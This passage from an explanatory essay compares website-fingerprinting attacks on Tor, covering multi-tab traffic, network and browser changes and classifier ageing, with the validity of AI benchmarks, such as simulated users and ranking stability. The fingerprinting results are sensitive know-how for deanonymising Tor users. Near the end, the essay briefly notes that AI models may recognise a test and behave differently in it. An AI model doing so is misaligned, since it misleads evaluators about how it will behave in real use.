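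Weighting by frequency does carry over to AI benchmarks. A system's expected success rate is the sum of w × s over all kinds of task, where w is the share of real-world work that each kind makes up and s is the system's probability of success at it. A system that solved 95 per cent of the 196 short tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 80 per cent of the 259 medium-length ones and 40 per cent of the 45 long ones would score 82 per cent on the benchmark. For an employer whose tasks were 20 per cent short, 30 per cent medium-length and 50 per cent long, its expected success rate would be 63 per cent.

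The adjusted score is less precise than the original because half of it depends on only 45 tasks. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the original. Reweighting also cannot account for kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out.

An employer also has to decide what to count. If a support department receives a thousand password queries for every disputed contract, an average over requests would barely reflect how well the AI handles the contracts. Weighting the same results by hours of work or by the seriousness of a mistake would give a different score. Traffic researchers can naturally count visits, but for general-purpose AI the unit depends on what the employer wants to know.

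## Scripted users and real users

Researchers can correct a score for base rates with arithmetic, but they have to measure the effect of users' habits by experiment. The scripts behind most fingerprinting scores load one home page at a time, but people open several tabs, go straight to inner pages, click a link before the page has loaded, and leave music or a download running. Most of these habits make classification harder, though reading several pages of one site can make it much easier.

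### Several tabs at once

Juarez and colleagues trained a classifier on single loads of 100 popular home pages. They then tested it on traffic in which a second page began to load between half a second and five seconds after the first. Accuracy fell from 77 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent, even though they counted an answer as correct if it named either page. Even with a five-second delay, which left about 30 per cent of the first page's trace free of other traffic, accuracy was still only 8 per cent.

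This was a severe test, because every visit overlapped with another and the classifier had not been trained on overlapping visits. If only a fifth of someone's visits overlapped, the same classifier would be right about 63 per cent of the time. Overlap is also less of a problem for the operator of an entry relay, who can tell different sites' circuits apart.

An attacker can also try to cut the stream into single page loads before classifying them. Wang and Goldberg (2016), in *On Realistically Attacking Tor with Website Fingerprinting*, first cut it wherever no cell passed for a second. This can also split a single page load, but recall fell only from 89 to 88 per cent when they applied the same rule to the training traces. Most pauses between pages should be longer than a second, since studies of ordinary browsing found that people stay on a page for about a minute on average.

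Some stretches of traffic contain two pages without a one-second gap. For these, one program decides whether there are one or two pages. If there are two, another program compares the cells around each outgoing cell with known examples, and picks the cell most likely to be the second page's first request. Wang and Goldberg counted a cut as correct if it fell within 25 cells of the right place:

| Contents of the stretch | Handled correctly |
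|---|---|
| One page, which should stay whole | 97% |
| Two pages with a pause of less than a second | 88% |
| Two pages, the second interrupting the first | 63% |
| Two pages loading at once in different tabs | 32% |

Wang and Goldberg did not try to separate three or more pages. Scripts produced all the traffic, and they acknowledge they don't know how accurate the whole attack would be in real use, because that depends on how people browse.

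Deng and colleagues trained 11 classifiers on scripted sessions with two to five tabs open, leaving the tabs' traffic mixed. Deep Fingerprinting reached an average precision of 0.46, and ARES, which Deng had helped design for multi-tab browsing, reached 0.78. Robust Fingerprinting was the most accurate of the 11 on traffic disguised by defences, but it scored only 0.03 on these sessions. Deep Fingerprinting did better than ARES on the genuine traces in GTT23. Each of those traces comes from a single circuit, so ARES's ability to separate tabs probably helped little.

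### Interrupted loads and background downloads

A user who clicks a link before a page finishes loading leaves the attacker with only part of a trace. Deng and colleagues imitated this by cutting off traces from 95 sites after a set share of the loading time. Deep Fingerprinting identified 93 per cent of visits from the first 80 per cent of the load, 75 per cent from the first 60 per cent, and 41 per cent from the first 40 per cent. Holmes, a classifier that Deng and others built for incomplete traces, identified 90 per cent from the first 40 per cent. An attacker who prepares for interruptions can therefore handle them fairly well, at least in a closed world.

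Background traffic is harder to deal with. Wang and Goldberg found that recall began to fall noticeably at about five extra cells per second. Chat programs may stay below that rate, but streaming and large downloads exceed it. The researchers first tried to remove the extra cells. A classifier that classified each cell separately was right 67 per cent of the time, but they estimated that it needed to be right more than 92 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which removed cells at the download's average rate, took out 55 per cent of the download's cells but also 39 per cent of the web page's. The fingerprinting classifier could hardly recognise the traces that were left.

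Mixing background traffic copied from the user's own connection into the training traces worked better. Recall was 69 per cent with music playing and 48 per cent during a large file download, with false-positive rates of about 3 per cent. This works only if the attacker has time to retrain for a particular user, and the false-positive rates are far too high for finding rare pages.

### Inner pages and longer visits

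In the browsing logs that Juarez and colleagues used, inner pages of the 100 most popular sites appeared about ten times as often as those sites' home pages. The researchers took 100 random addresses from the logs of each of three people, loaded them by script, and gave the traces to a classifier trained on home pages. When a page belonged to a site in the training data, the classifier identified the site correctly 15, 16 and 1 per cent of the time for the three people.

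Mitseva and Panchenko (2024), in *Stop, Don’t Click Here Anymore*, measured how much of this loss better training could recover. They collected 90 inner pages from each of 100 popular sites, and kept the number of training traces per site the same while varying the number of pages:

| Training traces for each site | Test | Deep Fingerprinting | Var-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many loads of one page | The same page | 93% | 96% |
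| Many loads of one page | Other pages of the site | 44% | 54% |
| One load each of many pages | Other pages of the site | 71% | 76% |

Training on a single page caused half of the loss, and the attacker can avoid that half without collecting more traces. With 15 loads of each page, accuracy on unfamiliar pages rose to 93 and 95 per cent.

People who open inner pages also tend to read several pages of a site in a row, which gives the attacker more evidence. The best simple method that Mitseva and Panchenko tried multiplies the classifier's probabilities for each site over all the pages visited:

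score(site) = p₁(site) × p₂(site) × … × pₙ(site)

Suppose the classifier gives sites A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the first page, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for the second. Multiplying each site's probabilities gives scores of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.06, so the method chooses A, although C was the most probable site for the second page alone. The method raised the accuracy of both classifiers in the table to nearly 90 per cent with two pages and about 95 per cent with three.

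The gain was even larger in an open world with 5,000 unmonitored sites. After three pages, the attack made no errors for about 60 per cent of the monitored sites, whereas classifiers that were given one page at a time failed on almost every site. A test with isolated page loads can therefore underestimate the danger to people who stay on one site.

These results assume that the attacker knows where each page load starts and which loads belong together. The second assumption was not critical. When four of nine pages came from other sites, a version of the method that gives more weight to confident predictions was still 97 per cent accurate. The operator of an entry relay can also group the pages by circuit. But a script chose the pages, and Mitseva and Panchenko excluded those that required a login. Private browsing histories would have been more realistic but are hard to obtain.

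Real visits to a site probably vary more than scripted ones, since trace lengths within a domain varied more in GTT23 than in the two scripted datasets that Jansen and colleagues compared with it. The true difference may be smaller, because recording stopped at 5,000 cells and this hid some of the variation in the scripted data. In one of the scripted datasets, the median trace reached that limit for about 70 per cent of domains, compared with 32 per cent in GTT23. Even so, a domain's real traces can include a failed connection, a single article or an hour of reading, and no script has yet reproduced that mixture.

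### Medical advice for people without medical training

Users affect how well a chatbot works even more than how well a traffic classifier does, because they supply the information and have to act on the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a preprint that *Nature Medicine* later published in revised form. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home.

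When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations suggest that both the AI and the participants contributed to the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, well below its score when given the whole scenario. Participants often left out important symptoms. Many who received a correct suggestion did not include it in their final answer, perhaps because it was listed with wrong ones.

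Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 61 per cent of the time. That is closer to the human result than the score the models achieved alone, but an evaluator relying on it would still have expected the tool to succeed nearly twice as often as it did.

The trial is also partly artificial because the participants were not ill. A real patient can feel where the pain is and has a stronger reason to read the answer carefully, but may also be frightened or confused. The models date from 2024, so the size of the gap has probably changed. A newer model might prompt users for missing symptoms and give clearer advice, but a higher score on complete scenarios would not show that it does.

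### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolated one of these difficulties. The researchers took one-message instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic problems and split them into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. On average, the 15 models tested scored 39 per cent lower than with the original instructions. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

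The researchers repeated each task so that they could measure a model's best results separately from its consistency. The best results fell by only about 15 per cent, while the spread between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then kept the early answer when new information contradicted it. The scores of leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell about as much as those of weaker models.

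No people took part, and the script withheld information in every conversation, much as Juarez's script overlapped every page load. Some real users explain everything at once, and others start again when a conversation goes badly. The 39 per cent is the loss when users withhold information, and the loss in real use depends on how common that habit is. The experiment shows that a scripted user can make a test harder as well as easier.

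### Simulated customers and human ones

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated user in an existing benchmark with people. In τ-bench, an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop, following company rules and using a database. A language model plays the customer from a written brief, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate was 77.8 per cent. The simulated customers were more polite and volunteered more details. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's.

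In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulator could change the score. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on the retail tasks was 67 per cent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 76 per cent when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. A developer who changed the simulator between tests of two versions of a product could mistake that difference for progress.

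The researchers then chose 18 tasks for people to attempt, three at each of six levels of difficulty, which made the agent's average success rate with simulated customers 50 per cent. With participants in the United States it was 45 per cent. The averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with people.

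Some of the surprising success on the hardest tasks is probably a statistical effect. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that completes a task one time in five on average will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so more runs would probably have moved some tasks out of the zero group. This effect can't easily explain the result at the 60 per cent level, although that level had only three tasks.

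Success was also higher for white Americans who spoke Standard American English (51 per cent) than for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (39 per cent), so one simulated customer can't represent both groups. The differences between participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

People who role-play customers also make mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human role-players and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the human failures and 40 per cent of the simulated ones. Some of the human errors, such as giving the wrong order number, would also happen in a real shop. But a participant can misread or forget part of a brief, whereas real customers know what they want. The success rate with human role-players may therefore somewhat underestimate deployed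 performance.

The automatic grading is also open to doubt. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the customers judged that the agent had succeeded in 71 per cent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those it marked as passes. They put the agent's success rate at about 68 per cent, close to the official 63.6 per cent, but the conversations they counted as successes were partly different. The customers can also be wrong, because they can't see whether the agent changed the database correctly.

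### Whether a better script is enough

More capable models have not reliably simulated users better. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of resemblance to real users into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, slightly above the newer GPT-5.1 at 73.5. More capable OpenAI models were better simulators, but the same was not consistently true in other model families. The study predates the leading models of late 2026, so the gap between simulators and people could be smaller today.

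The index is also a poor guide to which simulator best predicts an agent's success. For that, the researchers sorted the tasks into levels of difficulty and calculated

E = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. A perfect simulator would score 0. GPT-4o scored 0.096, close to the 0.081 between different groups of people, although its style of conversation was quite unlike theirs. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall but scored 0.172. A company that wants to estimate success rates should therefore prefer GPT-4o of these two, while one that wants to study how customers react to mistakes would have reason to choose GPT-5.1.

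Attempts to make simulators more human have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and E rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people did worse than most general-purpose ones. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, apparently because the simulators could not follow their briefs, so a lower score is not evidence of a more realistic user.

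*UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether a simulated customer follows its instructions, and scores this separately from the agent's performance. In one example, the customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. The agent's score may not reveal this error. This check is worth running first because it needs no human participants, but a simulator could pass it and still be far more patient and precise than real customers.

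To show that a simulator is good enough to estimate success, evaluators need to have people attempt a sample of the same tasks with the same agents. The sample should include easy and hard tasks, and the people should come from the main groups of expected users. The simulated results should differ from the human results by no more than the results of two groups of people differ from each other, both on average and at each level of difficulty. The causes of failure should also be similar, or developers will fix the wrong things. If an evaluator has adjusted the simulator to match people, the comparison should use new people and new tasks.

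Such a check is practical, because if the true success rate is about 64 per cent, roughly 350 independent human conversations are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Separate estimates for different groups of users would take a similar number of conversations per group. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. A stable ranking may be enough for choosing between two agents, even if every simulated score is too high.

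Traffic researchers can write scripts with more tabs, inner pages and interruptions, which help train better classifiers. But the researchers have no good record of how often Tor users do each of these things, so they can't check whether the scripts mix them in realistic proportions. AI evaluators can recruit people and find out how they behave, and some also have records of real conversations, which involve no role-play.

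## Changes of network, software and time

Even a script that browsed exactly like a person would still run on one connection, with one version of the browser, over a few weeks. An attacker's targets connect later, from other places and with other software. These differences usually lower a classifier's score. That matters less to someone choosing between classifiers if every score falls by about the same amount. But if one classifier leads another by 2 points in the laboratory and then loses 10 points more than the other, someone who relies on the laboratory ranking will choose the worse one.

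### From Australia to Canada

Shadbeh and colleagues tested five classifiers on the standard laboratory dataset, which came from the original Deep Fingerprinting study, and then on the data from their entry relay in Canada. In one test they trained the classifiers on monitored visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada. In another, they mixed visits from both countries in training and testing. Tik-Tok, the only one of the five not yet described, is Deep Fingerprinting with the times of the cells added. The table gives F1 at ten unmonitored visits for every monitored one:

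| Classifier | Laboratory dataset | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 |
| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 |

An attacker who chose the attack that scored highest in the laboratory would have detected 3 per cent of monitored visits from Canada. Deep Fingerprinting, which ranked third in the laboratory, performed almost as well as it had there. The laboratory dataset also covers different sites, so the first two columns differ in more than the network. The last two columns use the same pages, and they show that the large drop disappears when the training data include both locations.

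Kendall's tau measures how well a ranking survives. It compares the systems two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. Five classifiers make ten pairs. Between the laboratory and the Canadian test, four pairs kept their order and six reversed, so τ is −0.2. The laboratory ranking was therefore a slightly worse guide to choosing a classifier for use in Canada than a random ranking would be on average.

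### Time slots and delays

Robust Fingerprinting divides a page load into short time slots and counts the cells that travel in each direction during each slot. The standard settings divide 80 seconds into 1,800 slots of about 44 milliseconds. A round trip to the relay took about 223 milliseconds from the Australian client and 68 from the Canadian one. So each time the browser has to receive one file before it can request the next, the request from Canada reaches the relay about 150 milliseconds sooner, or three to four slots. After ten such exchanges the two traces are about 1.5 seconds apart, and the same image appears more than 30 slots away from its position in the training traces.

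Deep Fingerprinting uses only the order of incoming and outgoing cells, which changes much less than their timing. Tik-Tok also uses timing and still scored 0.872, so timing isn't always harmful.

Shadbeh and colleagues checked this explanation by widening the slots. With false alarms held at 0.5 per cent of unmonitored visits, Robust Fingerprinting's recall rose from 0.01 with 44-millisecond slots to 0.18 with 150-millisecond slots. It never exceeded 0.19, while Deep Fingerprinting's recall was about 0.94. Narrow slots explain only part of the drop in recall. Wider slots can absorb a single delay of 150 milliseconds but not ten in a row, and the two connections may also have differed in other ways.

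In a second check, the researchers trained the attacks on data from both locations and added a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds before each cell of the monitored test traces. Recall fell from 0.98 to 0.31 for Robust Fingerprinting and to about 0.30 for k-fingerprinting, while Deep Fingerprinting lost 0.03 and Tik-Tok 0.06. Holmes fell only from 0.96 to 0.79, although it had done worst in the move from Australia to Canada. Random delays are evidently a poor substitute for a real change of network, and an evaluator who had run only this test would have thought Holmes fairly robust to such a change.

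The tests on Conflux traffic, which Tor splits between two circuits, provide better evidence that latency matters. These tests included a third client in the United Kingdom, whose round trip to the relay was only about 10 milliseconds longer than the Canadian client's. Robust Fingerprinting had an F1 of 0.547 in Canada after training on visits from the United Kingdom, but 0.003 after training on visits from Australia. Deep Fingerprinting scored 0.389 and 0.379, so Robust Fingerprinting was the better classifier only when the training and test delays were similar. The British and Australian clients ran on the same hosting company's machines, so the type of connection is unlikely to explain the drop.

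In an older experiment the type of connection did seem to matter. Juarez and colleagues trained a classifier on visits from a university network in Leuven. It was right 67 per cent of the time there, but only about 9 per cent of the time on visits from New York and from Singapore. A classifier trained in Singapore was right 76 per cent of the time there and 69 per cent of the time in New York. The Singapore and New York machines were in data centres belonging to one company, and the researchers suspect that their connections were alike despite the distance. An attacker can't tell from distance alone which changes of location will reduce accuracy.

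### New browsers and old training data

A change of software can lower accuracy as much. Juarez and colleagues trained a classifier on visits made with version 3.5 of the Tor Browser. It identified 76 per cent of visits made with the same version, 72 per cent with the slightly newer 3.5.2.1, and 16 per cent with the older 2.4.7. Many versions were in use at the time because the browser did not update itself.

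The effect is at least as large outside Tor. *ResAware* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained six classifiers on ordinary encrypted web traffic from pages loaded in Chrome and tested them on the same pages in Edge and Firefox. Deep Fingerprinting's average F1 was 4 per cent, and the best of the six reached only 18 per cent. Tor users are easier targets in this respect because nearly all of them use Tor Browser, which gives everyone much the same settings.

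Web pages also change. When Juarez and colleagues loaded Google's German home page 40 times in mid-February, the traces fell into two groups, one clearly larger in trace size than the other, because some loads included a special drawing for Valentine's Day. Their classifier, trained once on 100 popular home pages, was right less than half the time nine days later.

Researchers call this loss of accuracy over time concept drift. Cui and colleagues argue that the term covers two problems. In the first, traffic shifts somewhat but each site keeps its characteristic pattern, and retraining or more varied training data usually helps. In the second, a site changes so much, for instance through a redesign, that its old pattern no longer identifies it, and the attacker has to keep learning new patterns.

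Shadbeh and colleagues measured ageing with their British client. They trained each classifier once, fixed its threshold, and tested it on new visits from the same place two and six months later:

| Classifier | F1 at the start | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.754 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.685 |
| Holmes | 0.966 | 0.740 | 0.622 |
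| Tik-Tok | 0.956 | 0.827 | 0.653 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.547 |

Robust Fingerprinting, whose accuracy had collapsed between Australia and Canada, lost the least accuracy over time. Only Holmes and Tik-Tok changed places in the ranking, so τ is 0.8. All five classifiers lost accuracy far more slowly than the 2014 classifier. Better methods, more training data and the choice of pages probably all helped. The pages came from sites outside the 10,000 most popular, and may change less often than the home pages of Google or a newspaper.

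Ageing mainly made the classifiers miss more visits to monitored pages. Robust Fingerprinting's recall fell from 0.955 to 0.673, while its precision fell only from 0.989 to 0.857. That precision is for ten unmonitored visits to each monitored one. The false-positive rate had risen by about 0.008 from nearly zero. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, that rise would reduce precision to about 0.08, making the six-month-old classifier unusable for an attacker looking for rare pages.

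In a longer study, Deng and colleagues trained 11 classifiers on Tor visits to 102 sites in March 2024 and tested them on visits from the following 16 months. Robust Fingerprinting was again the most accurate, at 69 per cent. Holmes reached 65 per cent, Tik-Tok 59 and Deep Fingerprinting 52. In the shorter study, Deep Fingerprinting was ahead of Tik-Tok after six months, and Holmes was behind both.

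On traffic without Tor, Fan and colleagues found that Robust Fingerprinting's performance fell much more over time than Deep Fingerprinting's. After 150 days, Robust Fingerprinting's F1 was 37 per cent and Deep Fingerprinting's was 61 per cent. Robust Fingerprinting coped better with a change of location, averaging 76 per cent over five other countries, compared with 85 per cent for Deep Fingerprinting. Most of its decline over time came in a single month, when it fell from 90 to 46 per cent while Deep Fingerprinting fell only from 91 to 87. Other conditions usually change during a test over time, and something in the network may also have changed that month, since web pages rarely all change at once.

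A classifier's robustness therefore depends on the change it faces and the conditions in which it is tested. Robust Fingerprinting did well against ageing on Tor but badly elsewhere, and its result in Canada depended on where the training visits came from. Calling a system robust is of little use without specifying the change.

### More varied training data

The simplest correction is to train on data from several networks. The five classifiers of Shadbeh and colleagues scored between 0.942 and 0.974 when trained on data from both locations. But the test visits came from the same two locations, so these scores don't show how well the classifiers would do at a third. Training on Australia and Canada and testing on the United Kingdom would have been a harder and more informative test.

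Nobody can collect traces from every network, so researchers make artificial variants of the traces they have, which they call augmentation. Bahramali, Bozorgi and Houmansadr (2023) introduced NetAugment in *Realistic Website Fingerprinting By Augmenting Network Traces*. It divides a trace into bursts, which are runs of cells in one direction, then randomly lengthens, shortens or merges some of them or inserts new ones. They trained Deep Fingerprinting on visits over good connections and tested it on visits over poor ones. With 5 training traces per site, augmentation raised accuracy from 48 to 66 per cent. With 90 traces per site, accuracy went from 85 to 83 per cent. Augmentation seems useful mainly as a substitute for real variety when an attacker has little of it.

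The choice of real training data also mattered. Bahramali and colleagues trained their own classifier, NetCLR, on ten visits per site over good connections, and it scored 95 per cent on good connections and 86 per cent on poor ones. When they trained it on poor connections instead, its score rose to 91 per cent on poor ones but fell to 86 per cent on good ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 5.

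Jansen's TraceMorph, a more specific method, produced the altered copies that raised Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy on genuine traces. It is meant for an attacker who trains at an exit relay and attacks at an entry relay. The client acknowledges every 31st data cell it receives, so the exit's record can be used to measure the round-trip time at many moments during the visit. A round trip crosses six links, three in each direction, and the entry relay is two links from the exit. TraceMorph estimates when each cell passed the entry by adding the travel time over two links to the timestamps of cells bound for the user and subtracting it from the timestamps of cells sent by the user.

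In Jansen's example, the round trip takes 120 units of time, so a cell takes 40 to cross the two links between the entry and the exit. The exit sends three cells towards the user at times 0, 10 and 20, then receives three from the user at 50, 60 and 70. The order is reversed at the entry, where the user's cells pass at 10, 20 and 30 and the exit's cells at 40, 50 and 60. Delays can therefore affect even Deep Fingerprinting, which ignores the times of cells, because they change the order in which cells pass a relay.

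TraceMorph then makes copies of each trace with the delays and congestion of other real circuits. With four such copies per trace, it beat the next best training method by 4 to 14 points on scripted visits for nine of ten classifiers. On genuine traces, it raised accuracy by 5 to 25 points over training on unmodified exit traces. Robust Fingerprinting had the smallest gain, from 11 to 16 per cent, so unfamiliar delays can't be the only reason for its low accuracy on real users' traces.

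Jansen also applied NetAugment to the scripted exit traces, and Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy fell from 79 to 66 per cent. When he moved the traces to the entry position before applying NetAugment, accuracy was 83 per cent, still below the 90 per cent achieved with TraceMorph. Adding random variation doesn't help, and may reduce accuracy, if it changes the wrong properties of the traces.

### Keeping a classifier up to date

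The obvious remedy for ageing is to keep collecting new traces. *SCSM*, a fingerprinting study from October 2026, tested this with only ten new labelled traces per site each week. With these updates, the right site was among the classifier's top three guesses 77 to 82 per cent of the time. Without them, accuracy generally declined. For 100 sites, the updates require 1,000 page loads a week, which one computer can manage easily.

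Updating works better for some classifiers than for others. Deng and colleagues updated each of theirs with ten new traces per site 480 days after the original training. Robust Fingerprinting reached 70 per cent and Deep Fingerprinting 43 per cent. NetCLR, which its developers designed for this situation, reached only 23 per cent. Its developers reported 93 per cent on good connections and 67 per cent on poor ones, also with ten new traces per site, after a gap of five years. The two groups used different sites and may have trained NetCLR differently, but a difference that large is a reason to distrust any claim of robustness that only a method's inventors have tested.

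Fan and colleagues tried to make the classifier depend on features that change slowly. The sizes and order of a page's files change little from month to month, even when network conditions alter the traffic. Attackers can't see these files when eavesdropping, but they can record them during their own training visits. The researchers trained one classifier on the files and used its output to guide a second one that took only traffic as input. With this method, Var-CNN's F1 after 150 days was 81 per cent instead of 73, and Deep Fingerprinting's was 66 instead of 61. They did not test the method on Tor, where fixed-size cells hide more of the page's structure.

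### Rankings of AI systems

The best-known experiment of this kind in AI had a more reassuring result. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems' ranking stayed largely the same, and the better systems often had a slightly larger lead on the new photographs than on the old ones.

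According to the researchers, the new photographs were of the same kind as the old ones and only slightly harder, and all the systems used the same sort of evidence. The move from Australia to Canada, by contrast, spoiled a clue that only some classifiers relied on. A ranking is likely to stay the same when a change makes the cases harder for every system, and likely to change when something that only some of the systems depend on is removed.

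Studies of language models fit this pattern fairly well. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) reworded the questions of six common benchmarks and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed relatively stable. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reworded the instructions given with the questions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. The wording changed the models' relative performance as well as their scores. Perhaps a reworded question is a little harder for every model, while a particular style of instruction suits the models whose training included it. Both studies predate the leading models of late 2026, which may be less sensitive to wording.

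The harness could matter more than the wording. A better harness raised GPT-4's score on a version of SWE-bench by more than 25 points, far more than the usual gap between adjacent models in a ranking. The ranking would stay the same if a better harness raised every model's score equally, but it would change if the harness suited one developer's models better. Readers can't tell which happened from a table in which each developer used its own harness. To find out, an evaluator has to run every model in every harness.

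### What goes out of date

A traffic classifier loses accuracy as websites change after it is trained. An AI benchmark becomes less informative because its tasks stay the same while developers keep releasing new models. By the time OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best score was already close to the highest that the benchmark's faulty tests allowed, so its scores could hardly distinguish the leading models.

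An out-of-date benchmark needs new tasks, much as an out-of-date traffic classifier needs retraining. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov and colleagues, 2025) automatically collects programming tasks from public projects, so evaluators can use tasks that are more recent than the models. But new tasks make scores harder to compare over time, a problem that traffic researchers don't have. If the best score rises from 40 per cent in March to 45 per cent in June, the models may have improved or the June tasks may be easier. Evaluators need to run some of the older models on the June tasks to tell the difference.

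AI systems in use can also become outdated, as classifiers do. A coding model may keep using an old version of a software library, or a customer-service agent may rely on instructions written before the company changed its prices. A benchmark that supplies a fixed copy of the code or the rules will not reveal this. An evaluator could copy the six-month test by setting up the system on one month's work, leaving it unchanged, and testing it on work from two and six months later.

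Testing under a deliberate mismatch should also work well for AI, because it doesn't require a record of real use. An evaluator can prepare a system with one set of instructions, one harness or one company's code, and test it with another. The change should be one that the system will meet in real use, since an artificial change chosen for convenience can fail to reveal the problem, as random delays did with Holmes. It should also be one that the user couldn't easily avoid. For example, an attacker who knows that the targets are in Canada can rent a computer there, and a company that buys an AI system can spend an afternoon improving its instructions.

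Small changes in rank may be due to chance. If two models each solve about 70 per cent of a 500-task benchmark, the standard error of the difference between their scores is nearly 3 percentage points, assuming their results are independent. Two models a point apart could easily swap places even if conditions stayed the same. Evaluators should therefore first repeat the original test on fresh tasks of the same kind to see how much the ranking changes by chance.

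## Flaws in data collection, and tests recognised as tests

The way researchers gather data can make a score misleading. If the same script closes the browser after every visit to a monitored site, a classifier can learn to recognise the script instead of the site. It will then do well on new traces from that script and badly on traces from people. AI benchmarks have similar faults, and AI models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

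### Signs of the script

Shadbeh and colleagues were especially exposed to this risk, since scripts made all their monitored visits and people made nearly all the others. When they cleaned their data, they processed the traces only in ways a real attacker could, and they tried to remove anything in their set-up that might make the attack look stronger than it was.

The start of each trace could have revealed whether a script or a person was browsing. A Tor client builds circuits in advance and keeps them ready, sometimes for minutes, until it needs one. The length of the wait is unrelated to the page, but it probably depends on who is browsing, because a script that opens page after page uses up its circuits faster than a person who stops to read. The researchers therefore removed the cells that set up the circuit, so that every trace began with the first request.

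The end of the trace was harder to clean. The script closed Tor Browser ten seconds after a page had loaded, or after 45 seconds if it hadn't. A closing browser may send some last data and end its open connections, which leaves a pause followed by a short burst of cells. The researchers removed the last two cells of every trace and then looked for the last pause of at least five seconds. If the burst after that pause began with an outgoing cell and either contained fewer than 100 cells or lasted less than a second, they cut it off.

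This rule was applied to all the traffic and shortened 53 per cent of the monitored traces but only 24 per cent of the background ones. A classifier could have used that difference to separate scripts from people without learning anything about the pages.

The rule can't have removed every such difference. If someone reads for ten seconds and then opens another page on the same site, hundreds of cells may follow the pause, so the rule leaves them in. Each scripted visit contained only one page. Deep Fingerprinting doesn't use the pause, but it could still detect a second page from the order of the cells and reject the trace because of it. The researchers also cut every trace at 42 to 47 seconds and 5,000 cells, which would have removed some of these second pages but not all.

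Flaws in data collection can also lower a score. For six of the 103 monitored pages, Deep Fingerprinting never reached a recall of 75 per cent, even with 200 training traces per page. Shadbeh and colleagues suspect that the background data included real users' visits to these pages, which would have trained the classifier to reject pages it was supposed to find. An attacker who collected background data in the same way would have the same problem.

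### Discarding short circuits

Most of the cleaning consisted of throwing circuits away. Each percentage below is a share of the background circuits that were left after the previous step:

| Reason for removal | Before Conflux | With Conflux |
|---|---|---|
| The connection opened more than 10,000 circuits | 8% | 75% |
| The first cells were in the wrong order | 5% | 67% |
| The timing of the first cells did not fit Conflux | Not applicable | 22% |
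| The circuit had fewer than 200 cells | 99.4% | 98.3% |

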